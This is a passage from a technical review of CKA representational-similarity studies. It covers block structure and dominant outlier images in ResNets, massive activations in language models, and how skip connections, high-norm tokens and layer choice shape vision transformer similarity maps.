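The main counterexample comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained ResNets up to ten times the standard width, with ten seeds for each size. In the wide networks, many layers formed a block structure. Representations inside the block were highly dissimilar between seeds, while those outside it still had some similarity. In narrow 38-layer ResNets, by contrast, corresponding layers of different networks were about as similar as the layers within one network would suggest.

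Width can't explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. A standard ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 64 channels in its widest stage, and Nguyen's widest network had ten times as many, or 640. Kornblith's group tested networks with up to 4,096 channels and found similarity scores close to 1.

The debiased estimator is also unlikely to be the explanation, because the ordinary estimator has almost no bias when a single component accounts for most of the variance.

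The choice of index could explain the conflict with Morcos's result. Suppose that two layers each have one component with variance 90 that the other lacks, and that they share a hundred components with variance 0.1 each:

| Index | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.10 |
| PWCCA | about 0.77 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.99 |

Nguyen's group would call these layers completely different, while Morcos's group would call them fairly similar. But this difference can't explain why Nguyen's result conflicts with Kornblith's, since both used linear CKA.

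The remaining differences are in the networks and their training. Kornblith's networks had eight convolutional layers and no skip connections, while Nguyen's wide ResNets had between 14 and 38 layers. Skip connections are probably not decisive, because Nguyen's group also found block structure in wide networks without them. Depth may matter more, since it gives a dominant component more layers to pass through. Nguyen's group also trained for 300 passes over the same 50,000 images and found that block structure appears when a network is large relative to its training data. This fits Vyas's finding that agreement across widths weakens when networks see the same images many times. Researchers would have to vary width, depth and training length independently in one family of networks to separate these explanations.

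It is also unclear how much the disagreement matters. The ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* were more than three times as wide, relative to the standard size, as any of Nguyen's, yet they could be merged without any loss of performance. Either those networks had no block structure, or two networks can differ in their dominant component and still be compatible in everything their later layers use.

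## Deep and wide networks whose layers look alike

In the wide ResNets that disagreed between seeds, the layers responsible for the disagreement looked almost identical to one another within each network. This similarity could mean that the network has more layers than it needs, or that one strong signal passes through many layers that otherwise differ, since CKA gives a high score in both cases.

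### Convolutional networks with repeated layers

Kornblith and colleagues took a ten-layer convolutional network without skip connections and made deeper versions by repeating its layers. They drew a CKA map for one network of each depth, and also reported the average accuracy of each design on CIFAR-10:

| Depth | Layers | Accuracy of the mapped network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
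| 2× | 18 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 4× | 34 | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| 8× | 66 | 91.9% | 91.3% |

Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but increasing it further reduced accuracy. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To see whether those layers still improved the representation, the team trained a linear probe on each layer. In the shallower networks, the probes became more accurate with depth, but in the deepest one their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. The remaining layers added nothing that a linear classifier could use. The probe results and the drop in the network's own accuracy would support this conclusion even without a CKA map.

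A ResNet with 62 layers did not have this problem. Its architecture gave its map a grid pattern, in which activations taken just after a skip connection resembled each other, while those from inside the blocks between skip connections did not. Kornblith's group also compared networks of different depths, with and without skip connections. The extra layers of a deeper network seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower one.

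### Block structure in ResNets

Besides their wide ResNets, Nguyen and colleagues trained a deep series with the standard width and between 32 and 164 layers. In both series, the smaller networks had the same grid pattern as Kornblith's ResNet. The larger ones had a large square block of near-identical scores, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Each stage works at a lower image resolution than the one before, with twice as many channels. The block appeared with every seed, though its size and position varied.

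These networks became more accurate as they grew deeper or wider, unlike the networks with repeated layers, so a block of similar layers is not a sign that training has failed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.5% at 32 layers to 94.2% at 56 and 94.4% at 164. Widening the 38-layer network tenfold raised it from 93.8% to 95.7%.

When Nguyen's group trained on only part of CIFAR-10, smaller networks developed blocks that they did not have with the full dataset, which links blocks to the amount of training data. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images but ten times as many classes, deep networks needed more layers before a block appeared, and the team added networks with 218 and 224 layers to find it. The difficulty of the task may therefore matter too.

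Nguyen's group then found that, inside a block, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. A map of the squared cosine similarity between layers' first components looked much like the CKA map. When the team removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost vanished. Doing the same to networks without a block hardly changed their maps.

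The layers inside a block still transform their input nonlinearly. Each applies a function that sets negative values to zero, and about as many activations were zero inside the block as outside it. This function would have had little effect inside the block if the layers had passed their input along unchanged or applied a linear map. So the dominant component persists through a series of nonlinear steps, and the CKA map shows little about what happens to the other components.

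### The images behind the block

A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), examined what the dominant component responds to by measuring how far each test image's activations extended along it. Most values were small, but a few images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant datapoints were the same throughout the block and looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different seed. In networks trained on microscope slides of tissue, they had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

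To test whether these images produced the block, the team computed CKA without them, leaving the networks unchanged. Removing the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the block in all three 164-layer ResNets they examined, and removing 1% was enough in one of them.

They also made single-color images by copying a photograph's top left pixel over the whole picture. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs they came from, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The second network showed the opposite pattern, and plain green had little effect on either. The dominant component therefore responds to a background color even when there is no object in the picture.

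Linear CKA is particularly sensitive to the dominant images because it compares dot products, which grow with the length of both vectors. Nguyen's group also tried cosine similarity, which ignores length, and a similarity that decays with the distance between two inputs. The blocks were weaker than under linear CKA, but the dominant images still affected both measures. Under cosine similarity, the dominant images form one group and the ordinary images another, with low similarity between the groups. Leaving out the dominant images eliminated the blocks under every formula the team tried, so using another version of CKA does not remove the need to check the inputs.

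The images that dominate a block can change while the block looks the same in the CKA map. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first component came to hold most of the variance after about 30 training steps. The CKA map changed little after the 20th of 300 passes through the data, but the dominant images kept changing for much longer, so the half-trained network scored low on similarity to its final version. In a 164-layer ResNet, one image that was dominant at the end of training produced no unusually large activations at passes 120 and 240, when the network also looked unlike its final state. Two snapshots from a single training run can therefore look as different as two networks trained from different seeds.

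### How outliers control the score

A small calculation shows how the same few images can make layers look alike within a network and different between seeds. Split each layer's Gram matrix $K$ into a body $B$, which describes the ordinary images, and an outlier part $O$, which comes from the dominant ones. Let the body have a Frobenius norm of 1 and the outlier part a norm of 3, and assume that the dot product of any body with any outlier part is zero. Each Gram matrix then has a norm of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}=\sqrt{10}$, and

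$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle B_1,B_2\rangle+\langle O_1,O_2\rangle}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.1\,c_B+0.9\,c_O$$

Here $c_B$ is the CKA of the two bodies alone and $c_O$ is the CKA of the two outlier parts alone. In the two extreme cases, the score is misleading in opposite directions:

| Comparison | Bodies | Outliers | CKA with all images | CKA of the bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of one network | unrelated | the same | 0.9 | 0 |
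| The same layer in two seeds | identical | different | 0.1 | 1 |

The outliers don't need to be extreme to have this effect. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the images are dominant and that each has an activation of length $a$ along a single direction. Let $v$ be the average squared length of the ordinary activations and $D$ their effective dimensionality. After centering, the ratio of the two norms is

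$$\frac{\|O\|_F}{\|B\|_F}=\frac{f(1-f)\,a^2\sqrt D}{v}$$

If 1% of the images are dominant and $D$ is 25, their activations need to be only about eight times as long as usual to produce a ratio of 3. The first component then holds 38% of the variance, but the outlier part accounts for 90% of the weight in CKA. If the first component holds half of the variance, that weight rises to 96%. In many of the layers inside Nguyen's blocks, the first component held more than half.

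The assumption that different seeds have unrelated outliers is realistic too. If two seeds have dominant sets that each contain 1% of the images and have none in common, the squared correlation between their first components is 0.0001. Even if half of each set is shared, it is only 0.24. (Researchers have since exploited this sensitivity to rewrite a wide network's CKA map on purpose while hardly changing what the network does.)

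The calculation shows what the published scores are compatible with, not that the layers in a real block have unrelated bodies or that two seeds have identical ones. For layers within a network, this can be tested directly by removing the dominant component or the dominant images. The block then disappears from the map, though some similarity remains, as in smaller networks. For seeds, the equivalent test would be to leave out the images that are dominant in either network and recompute CKA between the networks. Neither of Nguyen's papers reports this test, but the second has indirect evidence from networks trained so that no component could dominate.

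### Training networks without a block

The dominant images often share a background color, so Nguyen and colleagues first altered the colors of the training images at random. Dropping color channels and varying the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue reduced the blocks.

They also added a penalty to the training objective that acts directly on the dominant component. For a layer with centered activations $\tilde X$ whose first component carries variance $\lambda$, the penalty is

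$$\alpha\,\max\left(\frac{\lambda}{\|\tilde X\|_F^2}-0.2,\ 0\right)$$

The fraction is the share of the layer's variance that the first component holds, so nothing happens until that share exceeds 20%. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. It eliminated the blocks, and accuracy did not suffer:

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
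| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10× width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10× width | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10× width | 80.3% | 81.4% |

The differences on the full CIFAR-10 dataset are about the size of the variation between runs, while those on CIFAR-100 and the reduced dataset are larger. Nguyen and colleagues warn against attributing the improvement to the missing block, because the penalty may affect training in other ways. The results still show that these networks don't need a dominant component to reach their usual accuracy.

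With the penalty, corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds also became more similar. The same happened with networks pretrained on another dataset and with Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches during training and also eliminated the blocks. These results would be expected if the dominant components had been obscuring similarities between the networks. However, the penalty changes the whole course of training, so it may have created some of the similarity.

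### Layers that the network can do without

Nguyen's first study tested redundancy in two ways that don't rely on CKA. One used linear probes, as Kornblith's group had done. In ResNets without a block, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer throughout the network, but inside a block they hardly improved. Probes placed before and after each skip connection showed that the skip connections played a large part in preserving the representation.

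In the other test, Nguyen's group deleted the layers between skip connections one unit at a time, starting from the end of each stage. They left the skip connections in place so that the signal could still pass. In networks with a block, deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy. Networks without a block lost more accuracy under the same deletions, so the skip connections alone can't explain the result. Among networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds, the drop in accuracy seemed to depend on how large and distinct the block was.

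These tests support the claim that many layers in a block are redundant, but not the stronger claim that the layers have the same representation, because a layer can rearrange many minor components without making the classes easier to separate. The CKA map helped identify layers to try deleting, but the evidence that they are redundant comes from deleting them.

It is also doubtful that the dominant component causes the redundancy. The 164-layer ResNet trained with the penalty had no block and reached 94.5%, while a 56-layer ResNet with standard training reached 94.2%. The 108 extra layers added about 0.3 points at most, with or without a block. Deleting layers from the penalized networks would show whether those layers are still redundant. If they are, spare capacity probably causes both the redundancy and the block, and a network can have redundant layers that don't stand out in its CKA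 map.

The claim that different seeds produce entirely different representations inside a block is less well supported. CKA shows that the dominant components differ, which the background colors explain, but it can't show that the rest of the representations differ too.

Maps without a block are easier to interpret because no single component controls them. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep ResNets that had no block and were about equally accurate. Layers were most similar at the same proportional depth, so the middle of one network resembled the middle of the other, even if one had many more layers. This agrees with Kornblith's observation that extra layers fit in between the existing ones. Part of the pattern may come from the design, because these ResNets divide their layers evenly among the three stages, so every network lowers its image resolution at about one third and two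 thirds of its depth. Repeating the comparison on untrained networks of different sizes would show how much of the match depends on learning.

### Different errors at the same accuracy

Wide and deep networks also make different mistakes, which can be measured without a similarity index. Nguyen's group trained 200 ResNets with 62 layers and another 200 with 14 layers and twice the width. Their average accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 94.09% and 94.08%. For each test image, the team counted how many networks of each kind classified it correctly. These counts differed far more between the two architectures than between two groups of networks with the same architecture.

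For ImageNet, they enlarged the third stage of a standard 50-layer ResNet, either by adding layers until the network had 83 or by making the stage 2.8 times as wide. In one set of 50 networks of each kind, the deep networks averaged 78.00% accuracy and the wide ones 77.97%. Yet accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, when chance alone would produce about 50 such differences at the 5% level the team used.

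The differences were small even in the groups of classes where they were most consistent:

| Group of ImageNet classes | Number of classes | Wide networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations | 68 | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods | 62 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs | 118 | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Nguyen's group chose the first two categories using one set of networks and measured the differences in the table on another. In the first set, the gaps for structures and for consumer goods were about 0.4 points. Differences picked for being the largest usually shrink somewhat when measured again, so 0.3 is the better estimate.

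Nguyen and colleagues describe wide networks as slightly better on scenes and deep networks as slightly better on consumer goods. But class membership explained only 11% of the variance in how the two kinds of network differed on individual images. Most of the variation is therefore within classes, and the contrast between scenes and consumer goods accounts for little of it.

Blocks probably don't explain these errors, at least on CIFAR-10. Kornblith's group saw no block in their 62-layer ResNet, and a double-width 14-layer ResNet is among the smaller networks in Nguyen's study. So wide and deep networks without blocks can have similar representations at the same proportional depth and still fail on different images.

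### Massive activations in language models

Both of Nguyen's studies used image classifiers that were large for their training data, and in the second, Nguyen says that language models need separate study. Later work found that language models also have outliers, but these come from particular tokens rather than from images with a common background.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe individual activations thousands of times larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest reached about 2,600 in a layer with a median of 0.2. At most four such activations occurred in a text, always in the same two neurons, on the first token and on the first period or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same abrupt onset. It traces massive activations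 to one layer, after which the affected token's representation stays highly consistent from layer to layer, even when the input changes.

This is the pattern that produces a block in a ResNet. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved that it must produce a dominant direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activations and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths for all the other tokens. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the representation then satisfies

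$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ M+\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with the first. When $M$ is much larger than $R$, a single direction holds nearly all of the squared activation.

The team confirmed this in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In LLaMA3-8B, they removed the contribution that makes the first token's activations so large. The entropy of the representation, which measures how evenly activity spreads across directions, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. In the smaller Pythia models, the dominant direction emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

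Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not compute CKA, but the formula for outliers gives an estimate. Suppose the rows of the matrix are tokens from many 512-token texts, and the first token of every text has an activation vector with 100 times the norm of the others. If the ordinary tokens have an effective dimensionality of 25, the outlier part would determine more than 99.9% of the score. Any two layers with these outliers would have a CKA close to 1, however differently they represented the other tokens.

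Outlier activations lower the similarity score between ResNets trained from different seeds, because they occur on different images in different networks. In many language models they occur on the first token, which every text has, so they raise the score between models. Even partial overlap can produce a substantial score. Sun's group found massive activations only on the first token in LLaMA2-13B, but on both the first token and the first period or line break in LLaMA2-7B. If the activations on both kinds of token were equally large in LLaMA2-7B, the outliers alone would give the two models a CKA of about 0.5.

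In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found such inflated scores while training a small language model to imitate a larger one's internal activations. They compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B before this training began, using 200 texts of up to 512 tokens. CKA between the two models averaged 0.98 across a large block of middle layers, although one model solved about 24% of the problems in a mathematics test and the other 83%. The scores hardly distinguished one layer from another. Layers 1 to 15 of the small model all matched layer 6 of the large one best.

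The team found that a few neurons with very large activations dominated these scores. After they removed the top 1% of neurons in each model, the best-matching layers were closer to the same proportional depth, but the correspondence was still incomplete. No layer of the small model had its best match in layers 16 to 26 of the large one, and CKA between the two models' last layers was only 0.38. Removing the neurons also lowered the cosine similarity between paired layers, measured after a linear map had brought them to a common size, from 0.88 to 0.29.

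Yang and colleagues chose the neurons by their average activation over all tokens, whereas Sun's group defined massive activations as single values on particular tokens. Sun's group found that the neurons that are unusually active on many tokens are not the ones with massive activations, at least in two LLaMA2 models. Removing the top 1% of neurons may therefore have removed more than massive activations. Leaving out the first token of each text and recomputing CKA would separate the two effects.

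Massive activations distort CKA, but the model needs them. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their usual values instead left accuracy at 68.94%, so they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as constants that steer attention, and found that models given explicit constants during training did not develop massive activations. So in language models too, the dominant component is a product of training that other designs can avoid.

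The link between blocks and redundant layers is weaker in language models than in ResNets. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that the middle layers largely stop exchanging information between tokens, because many attention heads focus on the first token and contribute almost nothing. Csordás and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, argue that deeper language models make poor use of their additional layers. But in Queipo-de-Llano's own experiments, performance on text generation improved mostly in the second half of this compressed phase, so some of the layers that share a dominant direction must be useful.

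*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence about CKA. Across several models and datasets, the higher a layer's average CKA with the other layers, the less the model's loss changed when the researchers substituted that layer. High similarity may therefore help identify less critical layers in language models too. But substituting a layer is different from deleting it, and a high average could still reflect a few massive activations. Repeating the test that Nguyen's group ran on ResNets would require deleting the layers and measuring the model's accuracy.

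## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

A few very large activations can make most layers of a language model look alike in a CKA map. Skip connections can do the same, because they add each layer's input to its output. Vision transformers have a skip connection around every attention and MLP block, and many also have outlier activations. Both features could affect the best-known comparison between architectures.

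### The 2021 comparison

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues compared two ResNets with four vision transformers. One ResNet had 50 layers, and the other had 152 layers and twice the standard width. The transformers were ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the side length of an image patch in pixels. The group trained most of the networks on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million labeled images, and some on ImageNet alone.

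A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token. Each block updates the tokens twice, first with self-attention, which mixes information between them, and then with a small network called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch. The final classifier takes this token as its input, whereas a ResNet's classifier takes an average over all positions.

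For the CKA scores, Raghu's group used the debiased minibatch estimator with batches of 1,024 images and 10,240 images in total, and averaged 20 repetitions. Batches of 128 and a total of 2,560 images gave practically the same results. The group drew five conclusions:

- Uniform layers: nearly all layers of a transformer had similar representations, even the lowest and the highest, and the map had a regular grid pattern. A ResNet's map fell into stages, with low scores between lower and higher layers.
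- Matching layers: the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled about the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third.
- Distinct top layers: the last third of a transformer's layers did not closely resemble any layer of a ResNet.
- Early global information: the lower layers of a transformer draw on distant parts of the image and compute different features as a result.
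- Preserved location: even in the last block, most patch tokens were more similar to their own patch of the input image than to any other.

### What skip connections do to a CKA map

There is good evidence for the explanation of the uniform maps that doesn't depend on CKA. Raghu and colleagues compared what the skip connection carries, $z$, with what the layer adds, $f(z)$, using the ratio $\|z\|/\|f(z)\|$. This ratio was higher throughout a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet than in a ResNet. In the first half of the transformer, the class token passed through almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed more, and in the second half this pattern reversed.

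They also trained transformers without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it, which shows that the uniform pattern depends on skip connections. Removing the connections from a middle block made the two halves of the network dissimilar but reduced performance by only 4%, so the uniformity itself can't be essential to a transformer's accuracy.

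How high should the scores be if skip connections are the only reason that layers look alike? Let $X$ be the centered representation that the skip connection carries and $U$ the centered update that the layer adds, so that the output is $Y=X+U$. Suppose that the update is unrelated to the input, in the sense that no neuron of $U$ correlates with any neuron of $X$ across the images. Then $X^{\top}U=0$, and the formula for CKA reduces to

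$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}X\|_F}{\|X^{\top}X+U^{\top}U\|_F}$$

Now suppose that $X$ has $r$ times the norm of $U$, that both have the same effective dimensionality, and that the update uses directions in the space of neurons that the input leaves free. The norm of $U^{\top}U$ is then $1/r^2$ times that of $X^{\top}X$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/r^4}}$$

An update as large as the input gives a CKA of 0.71 between input and output, and an update half as large gives 0.97. These scores are higher if the input has a lower effective dimensionality than the update, and lower if the update uses the same directions as the input. In the extreme case, where both spread their variance over those directions in the same way, CKA is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is the size of the input divided by the size of the update. The two scores are then 0.5 and 0.8.

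High scores between neighboring layers are therefore almost automatic. High scores between the bottom and the top of the network are more informative, because the updates add up. A ViT-B has 12 blocks with two updates each. Suppose that each of the 24 updates is unrelated to everything before it, uses new directions, and has the same effective dimensionality as the original input. If the representation always has $r$ times the norm of the next update, and $a=1/r^2$, then CKA between the first and last layers is

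$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{a}{2+a}\left[(1+a)^{48}-1\right]}}$$

| Norm ratio $r$ | CKA across the first update | CKA across all 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A map that is uniform from bottom to top requires either a ratio of about 4 or more or updates that reinforce what is already there. The ratios in the 2021 study don't show which condition holds, because they use raw norms. A raw norm includes the average activation, which is the same for every image and which CKA removes.

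In either case, high scores show that the updates are small compared with what the skip connections carry, but not that the updates do little. Later layers do improve the representation. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, grouped 5,000 ImageNet images by their class tokens at each layer of six differently trained ViT-B/16 models. In all six, the groups matched the true classes better at deeper layers, except in the last layers of one model, which uses them to reconstruct its input.

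### Groups of similar layers

Later studies found less uniformity than the 2021 maps suggest. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and compared the class token at different layers. They used both CKA and cosine similarity, which compares each image's activations directly and is sensitive to rotation. The two measures followed the same trend, which suggests that skip connections keep features in roughly the same directions from layer to layer. The higher layers were all similar in the network trained on CIFAR-10, but in the one trained on ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers, and layers far apart were almost orthogonal.

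This doesn't contradict the maps of Raghu and colleagues, who also found, using norm ratios, that the class token changes strongly in the second half of the network. An image has one class token and often about 200 patch tokens, so a map based on all tokens mostly describes the patches. The uniformity may not extend to the class token, which is the one used for classification.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, computed the cosine similarity between each token's representations at different layers. In a wide range of vision transformers, the layers formed a few consecutive groups, with high similarity within each group and lower similarity between groups. To test whether the groups matter to the network, the team replaced individual layers in DINOv2-B, a transformer trained without labels. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same group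 but collapsed when it came from a different one.

They also trained a substitute for DINOv2-B that has only a few distinct blocks and runs each one several times in a row. It had to reproduce the original activations at every layer. A linear classifier on top of it was then tested on ImageNet:

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 2 | 81.2% |
| Substitute | 3 | 83.0% |
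| Substitute | 4 | 83.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 84.5% |

So the layers within a group perform similar computations, which a similarity score alone could not establish. The substitute still performs as many steps as the original, so this doesn't show that most of the layers are unnecessary.

Part of the similarity between layers depends on the training method. Stochastic depth, a common technique, skips randomly chosen layers during training so that the network learns to work without them. When Jacobs and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-100 with higher skipping rates, the layers became more alike. Another part comes from the architecture. The substitutes reproduced the activations of untrained transformers even better than those of trained ones, so layers can be alike before training.

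### High-norm tokens

Many vision transformers have a few patch tokens with far larger activations than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied these outliers in the largest DINOv2 model, where most tokens had a norm below 100 but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The outliers' norms were typically about ten times those of ordinary tokens. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Most were on patches that looked like their neighbors, such as plain background.

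The network seems to reuse these tokens to store information about the whole image. Linear classifiers identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time when given a single ordinary token and 79.1% of the time when given a single outlier token. Darcet's group trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. In these networks, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens.

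It is hard to predict which models have outliers. Among DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest sizes, but they also found them in base-sized models trained with labels or captions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in an even smaller model, DeiT3-S. In DINOv2-L, they saw a token that attracted a lot of attention without having a high norm, so attention maps are not a reliable way to identify outliers either. The 2021 comparison predates this work, and it is unclear whether its transformers had high-norm tokens.

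If they did, the effect on CKA depends on how the researchers built the matrix. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports that outlier tokens from different images are similar because the same few channels are very large in all of them. Suppose that 2% of tokens have ten times the usual norm and all point in one direction, and that the ordinary activity has an effective dimensionality of 25. If each token is a row, the outliers determine 99% of the score, much as the dominant images do in a wide ResNet. If each image is a row, with its 196 tokens side by side, outliers in different positions fall in different columns and no longer reinforce each other. The outliers then determine about one third of the score if their positions are random. Raghu and colleagues describe their rows as examples and their batches as sets of 1,024, which suggests that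 each row was an image.

High-norm tokens can't explain why the lowest and highest layers of a transformer look alike. These tokens appear partway through the network, so they would make the upper layers more similar to each other and less similar to the lower ones. They might, however, help explain why the top layers of a transformer resemble no layer of a ResNet.

No one appears to have published a CKA map of a vision transformer with the high-norm tokens removed. In a comparable check on language models, Yang and colleagues removed the neurons with the largest activations, which changed their map considerably.

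An existing method would allow the check without training a new network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons, whose effect appears after the MLP of layer 6. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having the large activations somewhere. Moving the activations to one extra token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. An analyst could make the same change, leave the extra token out of the matrix, and recompute CKA from the patch tokens.

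Models that already have registers need a similar precaution, because the registers take over the role of the outliers. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a DINOv2 model with four registers. Replacing one register's activity with its average had almost no effect, but disabling more of them brought back signals like the old outliers.

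The maps by Jacobs and colleagues are some evidence that similarity between layers doesn't depend on these tokens. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a token's vector, so 2% of the tokens can contribute only about 2% of the average. But any component that all tokens share raises every cosine score unless the analyst subtracts it first, as Jiang, Zhou and Zhu did.

### Which layers correspond

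The finding that half of a ResNet matches a quarter of a transformer depends on what counts as a layer. The 2021 maps include normalization steps and activations inside the MLPs as well as the outputs of whole blocks. About 60 of the 50-layer ResNet's plotted layers matched about 25 of ViT-B/32's. Plotting only the outputs of blocks would leave 16 points for the ResNet and 12 for the transformer, which could change the fractions.

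How uniform a similarity map looks also depends on where in the network the activations are taken. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) reports a grid pattern in a 50-layer ResNet, the same pattern Kornblith's group saw in a deeper one. The grid appears when activations from inside the residual blocks are plotted alongside those taken after the skip connections.

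Patch size could explain why a ResNet would need more layers to reach the same point. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In a standard 50-layer ResNet, the receptive field doesn't span 32 pixels until the end of the first stage, after ten convolutional layers. ViT-B/32 takes in 32 × 32 pixels in its first step. Some of the difference in the lower layers may therefore come from cutting the image into patches, which a convolutional network can do too.

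*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) used CKA to compare each layer of a vision transformer and a ResNet with a table of which objects tend to occur together. The transformer matched the table well by layers 6 to 8, while the ResNet needed its deeper layers to reach a comparable score. This agrees with the idea that transformers capture such relationships in earlier layers than convolutional networks do.

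Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, reached a different result with an index that doesn't use CKA. For each image, they found its nearest neighbor in representation $A$ and looked up how that neighbor ranks by distance in representation $B$. The information imbalance is the average rank, scaled by the number of images $N$:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\big\rangle$$

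The measure is close to 0 if the two representations have the same nearest neighbors and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. On 10,000 images, layers at the same relative depth generally matched best, even between a transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The exception was iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel.

ConvNeXt also begins by cutting the image into small patches, which may be why its layers correspond more closely to a transformer's than a ResNet's did. The two results also rest on different similarity indices, so they don't directly conflict. But the ratio of one half to one quarter is probably specific to the networks and layers that Raghu's group plotted.

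### Local and global information

The claim that transformers use global information early rests on direct measurements. Each self-attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens it draws on. Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head drew information in 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads drew on nearby tokens and others on tokens across the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads drew information over long distances. The small filters in the lower layers of a convolutional network can't draw on the whole image.

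They also measured effective receptive fields, the parts of the image that influence a unit, using gradients for 32 images. A ResNet's fields grew gradually from layer to layer, while a transformer's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through. Each transformer token still depended strongly on its own patch. That dependence was much weaker in the output of the attention layers before the skip connection was added, so it seems to come from the skip connections.

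To find out whether global heads compute different features, the group compared subsets of the heads in the first block with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA fell steadily as a subset's average attention distance grew, as expected, since a filter that covers only a few pixels can't reproduce a feature that depends on the whole image. Early access to global information is therefore probably one source of the differences between the two architectures' lower layers.

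Training affects how a vision transformer divides its attention heads between nearby and distant image patches. When Raghu's group trained the large and huge models on ImageNet alone, the lower layers didn't learn to attend to nearby patches, and the models performed much worse. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned to attend to nearby patches even when trained only on ImageNet.

The training objective matters as well. Walmer and colleagues measured attention distances in six ViT-B/16 models:

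| Type of training | Models | Heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or captions | a supervised ViT, CLIP | all global |
| Recognizing altered versions of the same image | DINO, MoCo-v3 | all global |
| Reconstructing hidden parts of the image | MAE, BEiT | both local and global |

All six models had many global heads in their first layers, so early use of the whole image is a general property of vision transformers. The steady progression from mixed to global heads that the 2021 study describes is not general, because the average attention distance in all six models dropped around layers 3 to 6.

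### Location and the class token

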